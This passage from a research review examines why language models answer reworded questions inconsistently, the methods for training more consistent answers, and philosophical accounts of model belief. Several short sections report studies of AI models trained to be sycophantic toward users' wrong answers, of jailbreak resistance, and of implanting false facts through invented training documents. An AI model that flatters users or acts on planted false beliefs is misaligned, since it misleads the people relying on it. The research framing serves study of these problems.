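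Near-ties need no difference in storage at all. Let $m$ be the log of the right answer's probability divided by that of its nearest rival. A rewording produces the wrong answer if it lowers this margin by more than $m$. If rewordings change the margin by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

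where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a lead of 41% to 39% would be lost 48% of the time, a lead of 75% to 25% about 14% of the time, and a lead of 95% to 2% less than 0.01% of the time.

Some rewordings change a model's answer even though the two answers are not almost equally likely under both wordings. In Jiang and colleagues' DirectX example, changing "created by" to "developed by" moved BERT's odds from almost even to about three to one for Intel, so something other than a near-tie must explain why "developed by" favoured Intel so strongly.

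The explanations can also overlap. A fact that appears only a few times, or in only one form, in the training data may have a small margin, which may disappear under an unfamiliar wording. Wu and colleagues' experiment fits this, since extra repetition raised the right answer's probability in new wordings even after the model recalled the fact perfectly in its original wording.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to find questions that a model answers correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. For each question, they would sample answers repeatedly to see whether two were nearly tied, prompt the model with the original text to see whether it could supply the fact at all, and use a probe to see whether the right answer was still detectable under the wording that failed. The studies described here used these methods, but on different models and different facts.

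## Experiments in making answers more consistent

A model that gives the same answer to every question, such as "London" or "I don't know", is perfectly consistent but useless. Any method that encourages agreement could make a model do this to some degree, so a study that reports higher consistency should also report accuracy and the abstention rate. The all-correct rate is another good check, since it rises only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly for more questions.

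### Pulling answer distributions together

The researchers who built ParaRel continued training BERT-base with a penalty for differences between its predictions for different wordings of the same question. To calculate the penalty, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to every candidate answer under each wording. They did not count how often two wordings produced different top answers, because that count changes in jumps and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights.

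Let $Q_n(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ under wording $n$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(Q_n \| Q_m) = \sum_a Q_n(a) \log \frac{Q_n(a)}{Q_m(a)}.$$

For each answer, it takes the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logs using the first distribution as weights. Swapping the distributions gives a different number, so the penalty adds both directions, for every pair of the $k$ wordings:

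$$L_c = \sum_{n<m}^{k} \big[ D_{KL}(Q_n \| Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \| Q_n) \big].$$

Suppose a model gives Edinburgh 80% and London 20% under one wording of the Redpath question, and 60% and 40% under another. The two divergences are 0.0915 and 0.1046, so the penalty is about 0.196. It falls to zero if both wordings give Edinburgh 80%, but also if both give London 100%, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. To stop the model from drifting towards a useless agreement, the researchers kept BERT's ordinary objective of predicting hidden words, $L_{MLM}$, and minimised

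$$L = \lambda L_c + L_{MLM},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency penalty.

They trained on only three relations, used three more to choose the settings, and tested on the other 25.

| Training | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (commonest object every time) | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |
| None (BERT-base) | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary objective only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
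| Both objectives | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency penalty only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training BERT on ParaRel's templates with both the ordinary objective and the consistency penalty raised consistency by 5.8 percentage points and accuracy by 1.8. The ordinary objective alone raised consistency by 2.7 points, nearly half as much. The consistency penalty alone produced the highest consistency of any trained version, but accuracy fell well below that of always giving the most common object.

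### Fine-tuning on reworded questions

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each training example paired a question with a paraphrase. Choi instructed the models to restate the question, write their own paraphrase, and check that they would choose the same option for both.

Choi measured consistency as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings. The paper reports the average standard deviation as a negative logarithm. The table converts it back, so lower values mean steadier accuracy. These results are for general-knowledge questions that Choi held out of training.

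| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 79.8% | 0.220 | 0.162 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 73.5% | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 82.1% | 0.139 | 0.132 |

Accuracy rose and the spread narrowed for all three models, but part of Llama-3.1-8B's large improvement may come from how Choi selected the questions. Choi kept only those that Llama answered reliably under one or two of the three wordings. The test therefore contained questions on which Llama happened to be inconsistent, and almost any further training would have made it look more consistent on them. The other two models, which Choi did not use to select questions, improved much less.

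A low spread can also come from consistent errors, since a question that a model always gets wrong has a spread of zero. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B was 34.4% accurate before fine-tuning but had a lower spread (0.15) than Llama-3.1-8B (0.26), which was 73.8% accurate. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's spread to 0.20 and its accuracy to 68.5%.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the damaging paraphrases they had generated from SimpleQuestions. They tested it with eight new paraphrases per question, discarding any that changed the meaning. The table shows the results for paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, which had not written the training paraphrases.

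| | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| All-correct rate | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Any-correct rate | 42.0% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

On SimpleQuestions, the all-correct rate more than tripled, while average accuracy rose by less than 5 points. The share of questions the model answered correctly under some wordings but not others fell from 36.3% to 17.6%. The pattern was the same with three other paraphrasing models.

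The any-correct rate may have fallen because the model made fewer lucky guesses, or because it lost access to some facts it had previously recalled for a few wordings of the question. Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so the results don't show whether training on ordinary paraphrases would have worked as well. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Rewarding answers that resemble each other

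Con-RAG uses reinforcement learning to train the generator in a system that looks up documents, and doesn't necessarily need correct answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* describes how the model samples $g$ answers to each of $n$ wordings. The reward for the $j$-th answer to wording $i$, written $o_{ij}$, is its average similarity to the answers given to the other wordings:

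$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um}).$$

Here is an example with three wordings and two answers to each, where similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise.

| Wording | First answer | Reward | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edinburgh | 0.50 | Edinburgh | 0.50 |
| B | Edinburgh | 0.75 | London | 0.25 |
| C | Edinburgh | 0.75 | London | 0.25 |

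The first answer to wording B matches three of the four answers to A and C, so its reward is 0.75. Training compares answers to the same wording, so it makes Edinburgh more likely under B and C and changes nothing under A. If the cities were swapped throughout the table, the same calculation would train the model to answer London.

When correct answers are available, the researchers add a second reward equal to the answer's word overlap with the reference answer. In the swapped example, the correct answer under B would then score 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, ahead of London's 0.75. They used this reward for the first four question sets below, but not for the last two, which call for longer answers. They measured accuracy on the first four sets as the share of answers that contain the reference answer, and used a model to judge it on the last two.

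| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.0% | 83.0% | 77.8% | 91.3% |
| HotpotQA | 42.0% | 48.0% | 62.5% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.0% | 40.0% | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| MuSiQue | 12.0% | 25.0% | 48.2% | 72.3% |
| ELI5 | 74.0% | 78.0% | 62.8% | 72.7% |
| Natural Questions | 61.0% | 59.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% |

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with documents retrieved separately for each wording. Consistency rose on all six datasets and accuracy on five. On Natural Questions, consistency rose most (from 41.5% to 55.2%) for questions whose paraphrases retrieved very different documents. On MuSiQue, the trained model was right only a quarter of the time, but its answers agreed on 72.3% of pairs, so most of that agreement must have been between wrong answers. The study doesn't report how often the models abstained.

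The paper reports larger gains in exact-match scores, but some of these gains come from a change in the form of the answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact-match accuracy rose by 11 points, while the share of answers containing the reference answer rose by only 3.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA using only the consistency reward, without the accuracy reward. Exact-match accuracy rose from 42.0% to 51.5%, which they cite as evidence that consistency training improves accuracy. But the share of answers containing the reference answer rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%, so the model probably learned mainly to give the answer without extra words. Consistency rose from 73.0% to 79.0%. With both rewards, consistency reached 81.8%, and 68.0% of answers contained the reference answer.

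### Uniform phrasing or uniform facts

Con-RAG measures similarity with BLEU, a score devised for machine translation. In its simplest form, BLEU is the share of one answer's words that also appear in the other, with a penalty if the first answer is shorter. BLEU has the same weakness as word-overlap F1. "She died in Edinburgh" and "She died in London" score 0.75, while "Edinburgh" and "She died in Edinburgh" score only 0.05 or 0.25, depending on which comes first. A model could therefore increase its reward by wording every answer the same way, even if it changed the city.

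On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers made answers more similar in wording but less consistent in meaning. BLEU similarity between answers rose from 14.2% to 37.1%, while consistency as rated by a model judge fell from 53.2% to 36.2%. Accuracy also fell, from 61% to 22%.

Con-RAG doesn't show this pattern, since the judge's consistency scores rose along with BLEU. The researchers also repeated the Natural Questions training with the embedding-based BERTScore as the reward instead of BLEU. BLEU similarity fell from 22.8% to 18.5%, but judged consistency stayed about the same (60.1%, compared with 59.3% for the BLEU reward). The gain in judged consistency therefore doesn't seem to depend on rewarding identical words. BERTScore isn't an ideal check, because it can also give high scores to contradictory sentences on the same topic.

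Without an accuracy reward, the model could still learn to give an uninformative answer that fits every wording. For the longer answers, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. A weaker penalty always allows a higher consistency reward, so they advise choosing the penalty's strength based on accuracy on separate questions.

### When the shared answer is wrong

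Researchers can also train a model on its own majority answer. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question in several wordings. If it gives the same answer to more than half of them, they train it to give that answer to all of them. A second part of the training moves the model's predictions for wordings where it is less confident towards those for wordings where it is more confident. If no answer has a majority, they skip the question.

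Across 11 datasets, the method raised agreement by an average of 11.6% and F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9%. An earlier method, which pulls the model's output for each wording towards the average across all wordings, barely changed agreement. However, the tasks had a fixed set of labels, and the majority answer is much more likely to be right on such tasks than on questions about obscure facts. GPT-4.1-mini got most SimpleQA questions wrong, so training it on majority answers to questions like these would mostly reinforce mistakes.

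In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied seven kinds of consistency training to models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of these models tended to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic question, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). Depending on the method, consistency training weakened this tendency in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that such training tends to suppress unstable behaviour and strengthen behaviour that is already stable. By this argument, it would tend to strengthen a misconception that a model repeats under most wordings.

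In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with a narrower aim. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond as it would if the prompt didn't contain an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own belief about the answer, which made the model less susceptible to such cues. The training target is the model's own response to the question without the cue, so the model learns to repeat any error in that response. The study wasn't about paraphrased questions.

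### Voting over several wordings

Some methods combine several of a model's answers without changing the model. The simplest is to reword the user's question several times and return the most common answer. Suppose a model answers Edinburgh under 70% of wordings and London under the rest. Two users with different wordings would get the same answer 58% of the time. If the system took a majority vote over five random wordings for each user, Edinburgh would win 84% of the time, and the two users would get the same answer 73% of the time.

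Voting makes the model's most common answer even more common, whether or not it is correct. In this example, voting would raise accuracy from 70% to 84%. But if the model gave the wrong answer, London, under 70% of wordings, voting would raise agreement by the same amount and lower accuracy from 30% to 16%.

This may be why voting did little for accuracy on SimpleQA. Among the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, taking the majority grade changed accuracy by −3.4 to +0.1 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the changes ranged from −4.2 to +3.4 points. Voting over answers could do somewhat better, because the study counted grades rather than answers. If a model gives the correct answer, Edinburgh, three times and names five different wrong cities once each, the majority grade is "incorrect" even though Edinburgh is the most common answer.

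Repeating the same wording helps even less when sampling has little randomness. *Global-Liar* (2024), a study of how well GPT models judge whether statements are true, took majority votes over five identical queries. The votes were no more accurate than single answers at temperatures up to 1, and generally improved accuracy only at higher temperatures.

### Asking the model to choose

In their 2023 study, Raj and colleagues had the model choose among its own answers, a method they call Ask-to-Choose. A second model writes four paraphrases of a question, and the main model answers each one. The main model then receives the question again with a list of its earlier answers and the option "Don't know the correct answer", and picks one. The table gives the results on TruthfulQA. Consistency is the entailment score, and the accuracy score measures how closely an answer resembles the reference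 answers.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy score before | Accuracy score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 35.5 | 84.4 | 43.9 | 45.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 26.5 | 66.3 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 24.9 | 10.3 | 43.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.6 | 9.8 | 46.9 | 60.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.3 | 7.2 | 42.6 | 50.0 |

The method made two models much more consistent and the other three less consistent. Raj and colleagues suspect that those three didn't follow the instruction to choose from the options. When asked for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, Llama 2 ignored the options and wrote a passage about the chemicals that make peppers hot. Its accuracy score still rose, but a second score, based on shared words, fell from 43.2 to 40.6. Neither score directly measures whether an answer is true.

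The large gains for text-davinci-003 and Flan-T5 XL probably overstate the improvement users would notice. In the test, every reworded version of a question came with the same list of answers, which makes agreement easier. Two people who typed different wordings could get different lists, because each question would be processed separately. The paper doesn't report how often models chose "Don't know", so some of the matching answers could be abstentions.

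### Self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues tried a method that requires fewer resources, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then answers with all of them in its context. They tested it on part of SimpleQA and reported that six of seven models gave more correct answers. The last two columns below add the accuracy among attempted answers, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones.

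| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy if attempted, before | Accuracy if attempted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
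| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Most of the models mainly abstained less. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so its attempted answers became less reliable. This is worse for a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong name. The strongest evidence for the method is GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o, the only model that Faghih and colleagues count as not improving, gave fewer correct answers, but a larger share of its attempts were right.

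The experiment didn't measure consistency. That would have required starting from several wordings of each question and checking whether self-paraphrasing made the final answers agree more often.

### Cost and transfer

Training takes a lot of computation, but only once, and answering each question afterwards takes no more than before. The Con-RAG researchers retrained the whole generator on eight high-end graphics processors. They chose BLEU partly because BERTScore increased the processors' power use by 37%. Ask-to-Choose requires six model calls for every question, and voting over five wordings requires generating the paraphrases and five answers, while self-paraphrasing can fit into one longer call.

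Researchers can also change a model's internal activations while it answers, without retraining it. According to Hejabi and colleagues, these methods generally improve performance less than fine-tuning does.

Training is more useful if the gains carry over to facts and wordings outside the training data. The ParaRel experiment tests this most directly for new relations, because its 5.8-point gain came entirely from relations left out of the consistency training. But when the researchers then trained the improved BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, it did no better on paraphrased questions than ordinary BERT.

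The all-correct rate of Yu and colleagues' model rose by 8 to 13 points on SimpleQuestions, the source of its training questions, and by 3 to 5 points on PopQA. Con-RAG also kept part of its gain on a dataset it had not trained on. Training on ELI5 raised its consistency on Natural Questions from 53.2% to 56.8%, compared with 59.3% after training on Natural Questions itself, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. Training on Natural Questions raised its consistency on ELI5 from 62.8% to 69.5%, and accuracy stayed at 74%.

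## Whether models that change their answers hold beliefs

When a model answers that Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh, it is natural to describe it as believing that she died there. If it answers London when someone rewords the question, that description looks doubtful. The doubt rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A belief is about a fact, not about a sentence.
2. Someone who believes a fact therefore gives the same answer however the question is worded.
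3. Language models often give different answers to reworded questions.
4. So language models don't have beliefs.

Even if the first three steps are true, they don't support such a broad conclusion. They show at most that a model lacks beliefs about the facts on which its answers vary. The second step is also too strong, because it isn't true of people.

### People who answer both ways

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) describes two invented people whose answers depend on the situation. Ellen studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a male anarchist. Geraldine sincerely tells a friend that her son doesn't smoke marijuana. But she becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her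 therapist that he smokes it.

Schwitzgebel also gives the more ordinary example of people he knew at college, many of whose surnames he would recognise if someone suggested them but can't recall unprompted. Calderon and colleagues found something similar in models, which could often pick out an answer in a multiple-choice question even when they couldn't produce it themselves.

A rational person can even give contradictory answers without forgetting anything or reasoning badly. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, quotes an example devised by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a famous city called Londres, and says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and agrees that "London is not pretty". He still stands by his French sentence because he doesn't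 realise that Londres and London are the same city, and he couldn't discover this by logic alone, however good a logician he is.

Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, one popular response is that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Lewis instead accepts that Pierre is consistent and rejects the simple theory that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" reports a belief in exactly what "London is pretty" expresses.

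As a counterexample, Lewis imagines a world where the beautiful city Pierre heard about was Bristol, renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, while London itself decayed into slums. Everything Pierre believes would be true there, although London would not be pretty. His belief is therefore about whichever city plays a certain role in his thinking, and two cities could play the roles that London plays for him. This complicates the first step of the argument, because a belief can be about the world rather than a sentence and still depend on how the believer identifies its object.

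Some models may be in Pierre's position when they answer differently under two names for one footballer. But his excuse doesn't apply to the models that could match brand and generic drug names and still answered less accurately when one replaced the other. It also doesn't apply when a rewording keeps the name. "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" identify her by the same name, and a competent reader of English knows that the two phrases mean the same. Kripke's example shows that a rational believer doesn't always give the same answer, but Pierre's excuse covers only some of the inconsistency in models.

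### Near ties and confident contradictions

A model's answer can change even when little has changed inside the model. When two answers are nearly tied, greedy decoding can switch between them when each probability moves by only 0.02. Another model might give the same two answers because its probabilities have nearly reversed. The table compares the two cases for the Redpath question, with Edinburgh and London as the only possible answers.

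| | Near tie | Confident contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Edinburgh, wording A | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Probability of Edinburgh, wording B | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average over both wordings | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Greedy answers | Edinburgh, then London | Edinburgh, then London |
| Two sampled answers differ, same wording | 50.0% | 9.5% |
| Two sampled answers differ, different wordings | 50.0% | 90.5% |

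Neither the greedy answers nor the average probability distinguishes the two cases, so a study needs to report the probabilities under each wording. If a company doesn't disclose probabilities, a same-wording control can distinguish the cases, as the last two rows show.

A near tie between two answers is compatible with a stable degree of belief of about one half, although the model answers "Edinburgh" flatly where a person might say "Edinburgh or London, I'm not sure". No single degree of belief describes a model that confidently contradicts itself when the wording changes. An average of 0.5 would be misleading, because the model doesn't act as if it were uncertain under either wording. Schwitzgebel likewise distinguishes Ellen and Geraldine, who confidently assert one thing in some situations and the opposite in others, from someone who is 60% confident.

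Real examples can fall between these extremes, as BERT's answers about DirectX did. The probability that a model gives an answer may not equal its degree of belief that the answer is true.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes it.

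Someone can hold a belief and still give an answer that conflicts with it. A stingy host may deny having any beer, and a guest may misunderstand a question and answer it wrongly. Misreading a confusing paraphrase could similarly explain a model's wrong answer. That explanation doesn't apply if the model understands both questions but still answers Edinburgh to one and London to the other.

Schwitzgebel would say that a person with such mixed dispositions is in between believing and not believing. Once we know all of her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she "really" believes. How we should describe her depends on our purpose. We can say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but we shouldn't say so if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking.

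Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief is difficult to apply in full to a language model. He intended it for human beings, and the relevant dispositions include those to have conscious experiences, such as surprise. If models have no experiences, even one that answered perfectly consistently would lack some of these dispositions. Someone who considers only the behavioural dispositions can still describe a model as an in-between case of belief, but this modifies the account.

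Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is only a pattern of dispositions. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) contrasts Schwitzgebel's account, on which it is, with "deep" accounts, on which a belief is whatever causes the pattern. On a deep account, even a complete record of a model's answers might not settle what it believes.

### Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

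*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) ties belief to a method of prediction. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. If this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably across many situations, the system is a believer. Dennett applies the method to people, animals, chess computers and even thermostats.

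The method starts by assuming that a system has no contradictory beliefs, and relaxes that assumption if the system's behaviour requires it. Suppose a model has read about Redpath's death and is asked where he died. If it answers "Edinburgh" to nine of ten wordings of the question, we can predict its answers well by attributing a belief to it. But if "passed away" always produces "Edinburgh" and "expired at" always produces "Southampton", for Redpath and everyone else, we can predict its answers better with a rule about the wording, and attributing a belief adds nothing to the prediction.

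Dennett also warns that language can make a conviction look more definite than it is. A person who has to put a vague view into words may end up committed to something more precise. A model that must name one city when it gives two almost the same probability creates a similarly misleading impression.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single degree of belief predicts what a model does. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, nine models answered 16 prompts. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked the model to make a decision or accept a bet.

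Smolin and Wilder then estimated one number $z$ for each case, between 0 and 1, and assumed that the chance of taking action $j$ follows

$$\log \frac{P(a_j = 1)}{1 - P(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}.$$

Each prompt $j$ has its own constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The paper estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

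The study also presented the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above a third, offered a bet that won two points or lost one, or told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three should lead to the same decision. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet, but the strongest models mostly did not show these effects.

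This is good evidence that the concept of belief helps predict how capable models behave, at least when they make decisions under uncertainty. It doesn't test paraphrased factual questions, so a model could score highly and still give inconsistent answers about obscure birthplaces.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a model's belief may be partly specific to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning they followed. If rewording a question changes a model's reasoning, each conversation may contain a fairly steady view, even though the views in different conversations conflict.

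### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead. They argue that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs by itself, whereas researchers can inspect its internal numbers directly. An internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

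- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, works for combinations of statements, and stays the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

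Each requirement is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't have it either.

The coherence requirement applies to a model's internal representations, not its outputs. A model might represent it as true under both wordings that Redpath died in Edinburgh, yet still answer London under one of them. Its representation would then be coherent, but the model would not be using it properly. If the representation changed with the wording, it would fail the coherence requirement. Outputs alone don't show which failure occurred. The work on hidden knowledge makes the first plausible, although it tested only one wording per question.

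The methods for reading such representations can fail too. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes may have detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether most people believe a statement. So if a probe gives different readings for two wordings, the model's representation may still be consistent.

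### An early test on small models

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues (2021) tested whether models with about 100 million parameters met several conditions for belief. They first fine-tuned the models to answer questions or judge statements. The models gave the same answer to both questions in 69.5% of paraphrase pairs about relations between people, places and organisations, and in 25.8% of pairs from a harder set built from Wikidata.

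The Wikidata figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency. The paraphrases could also change the person's name, for example from Mary Good to Mary Lowe Good. Some questions had several correct answers, so two different awards she won would count as a disagreement.

The models were also inconsistent in their reasoning. When they correctly judged a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they were right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. But when they wrongly rejected the consequence, they also rejected the original statement, as consistency requires, only 16.5% of the time.

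Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, and that such qualities come in degrees. The models' scores varied greatly with accuracy. On the first question set, paraphrase consistency was 91.8% when the model answered the original question correctly and 61.4% when it didn't. The researchers also acknowledged that counting a belief as changed only when the output changes ignores shifts in the underlying probabilities, which matters when answers are nearly tied.

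### Implanted false facts

A model can repeat a claim under many wordings without using it in other tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore tested what they call belief depth by giving models false facts and checking how far the effects spread. One of their 24 false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether a model had absorbed it, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

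The researchers compared three ways of implanting false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents written as if those facts were true. A judge model classified each response as consistent with either the false fact or the real one.

- **Prompting** often led the model to use the claim, but it tended to give the claim up when challenged.
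- **Editing the weights** sometimes implanted one aspect of a claim without affecting related answers.
- **Fine-tuning on documents** usually affected related tasks as well, and the model often defended the claim through a four-turn debate.

With fine-tuning, plausible claims about recent events held up well, whereas claims that contradicted basic science were fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Ellen relates to her rule about Spanish nouns in much the same way.

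Asking a model to find an error isn't a neutral rewording, because it suggests that the text contains one. But that suggestion alone doesn't explain the result for gravity, since models given more plausible false facts usually failed to identify them under the same instruction.

Slocum and colleagues also looked at internal representations. Ordinary truth probes tended to classify the implanted claims as true, except for the most implausible ones. In a stricter test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. As the researchers point out, a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, since it could reflect some oddity of the invented documents.

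### Agreement across related facts

People who know a fact usually know other things connected with it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer is more resistant to misleading context when the model also knows related facts. In a pilot study, they chose 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, so giving the same answer every time did not guarantee that the model would keep to it.

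For their main experiment, they collected 2,000 questions and an average of about eight related questions for each. One of their examples asks which Brazilian became vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, and the related questions could concern other parts of his career. If $p^*$ is the share of correct answers to the main question and $p_i$ the share for related question $i$, the score is

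$$S = p^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{1/m}.$$

This score multiplies the accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of the accuracies on the $m$ related questions. With eight related questions, a model that always answers the main question and seven of the related ones correctly, but answers the eighth correctly only 10% of the time, scores 0.1^(1/8) ≈ 0.75.

Xu and colleagues then took only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In one test, other speakers in the prompt gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate. In another, misleading text appeared to come from sources such as a blog or an academic paper. The table shows what percentage of its accuracy each model lost.

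| Model | Other speakers, low score | Other speakers, high score | Cited sources, low score | Cited sources, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Every model kept more of its accuracy on facts whose related questions it also answered well. This doesn't show that the connections between facts kept the answers accurate, because facts with high scores on related questions may concern better-known people, about whom the model had seen more text. The score also measures the correctness of the related answers rather than their agreement with each other, so a coherent set of false beliefs would score poorly.

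Changing an answer because of misleading context doesn't always show a failure of belief, since a person can reasonably reconsider when several apparently informed speakers disagree with them. The case for calling a belief fragile is stronger when the context only mentions true facts about someone other than the person the question is about, because those facts are not evidence against the right answer.

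A training experiment by Xu and colleagues separates consistency across paraphrases from resistance to pressure more directly. They trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it had initially got wrong. Training on paraphrases and stylistic variants brought its accuracy to 92.4%, but its accuracy under misleading context averaged only 30.9%. After further training to give the same answer with different background text in the prompt, its basic accuracy was about the same, at 93.0%, but its accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%. The model may have improved partly by learning to ignore surrounding text, which would be a drawback when that text contains a genuine correction.

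### One fact at a time

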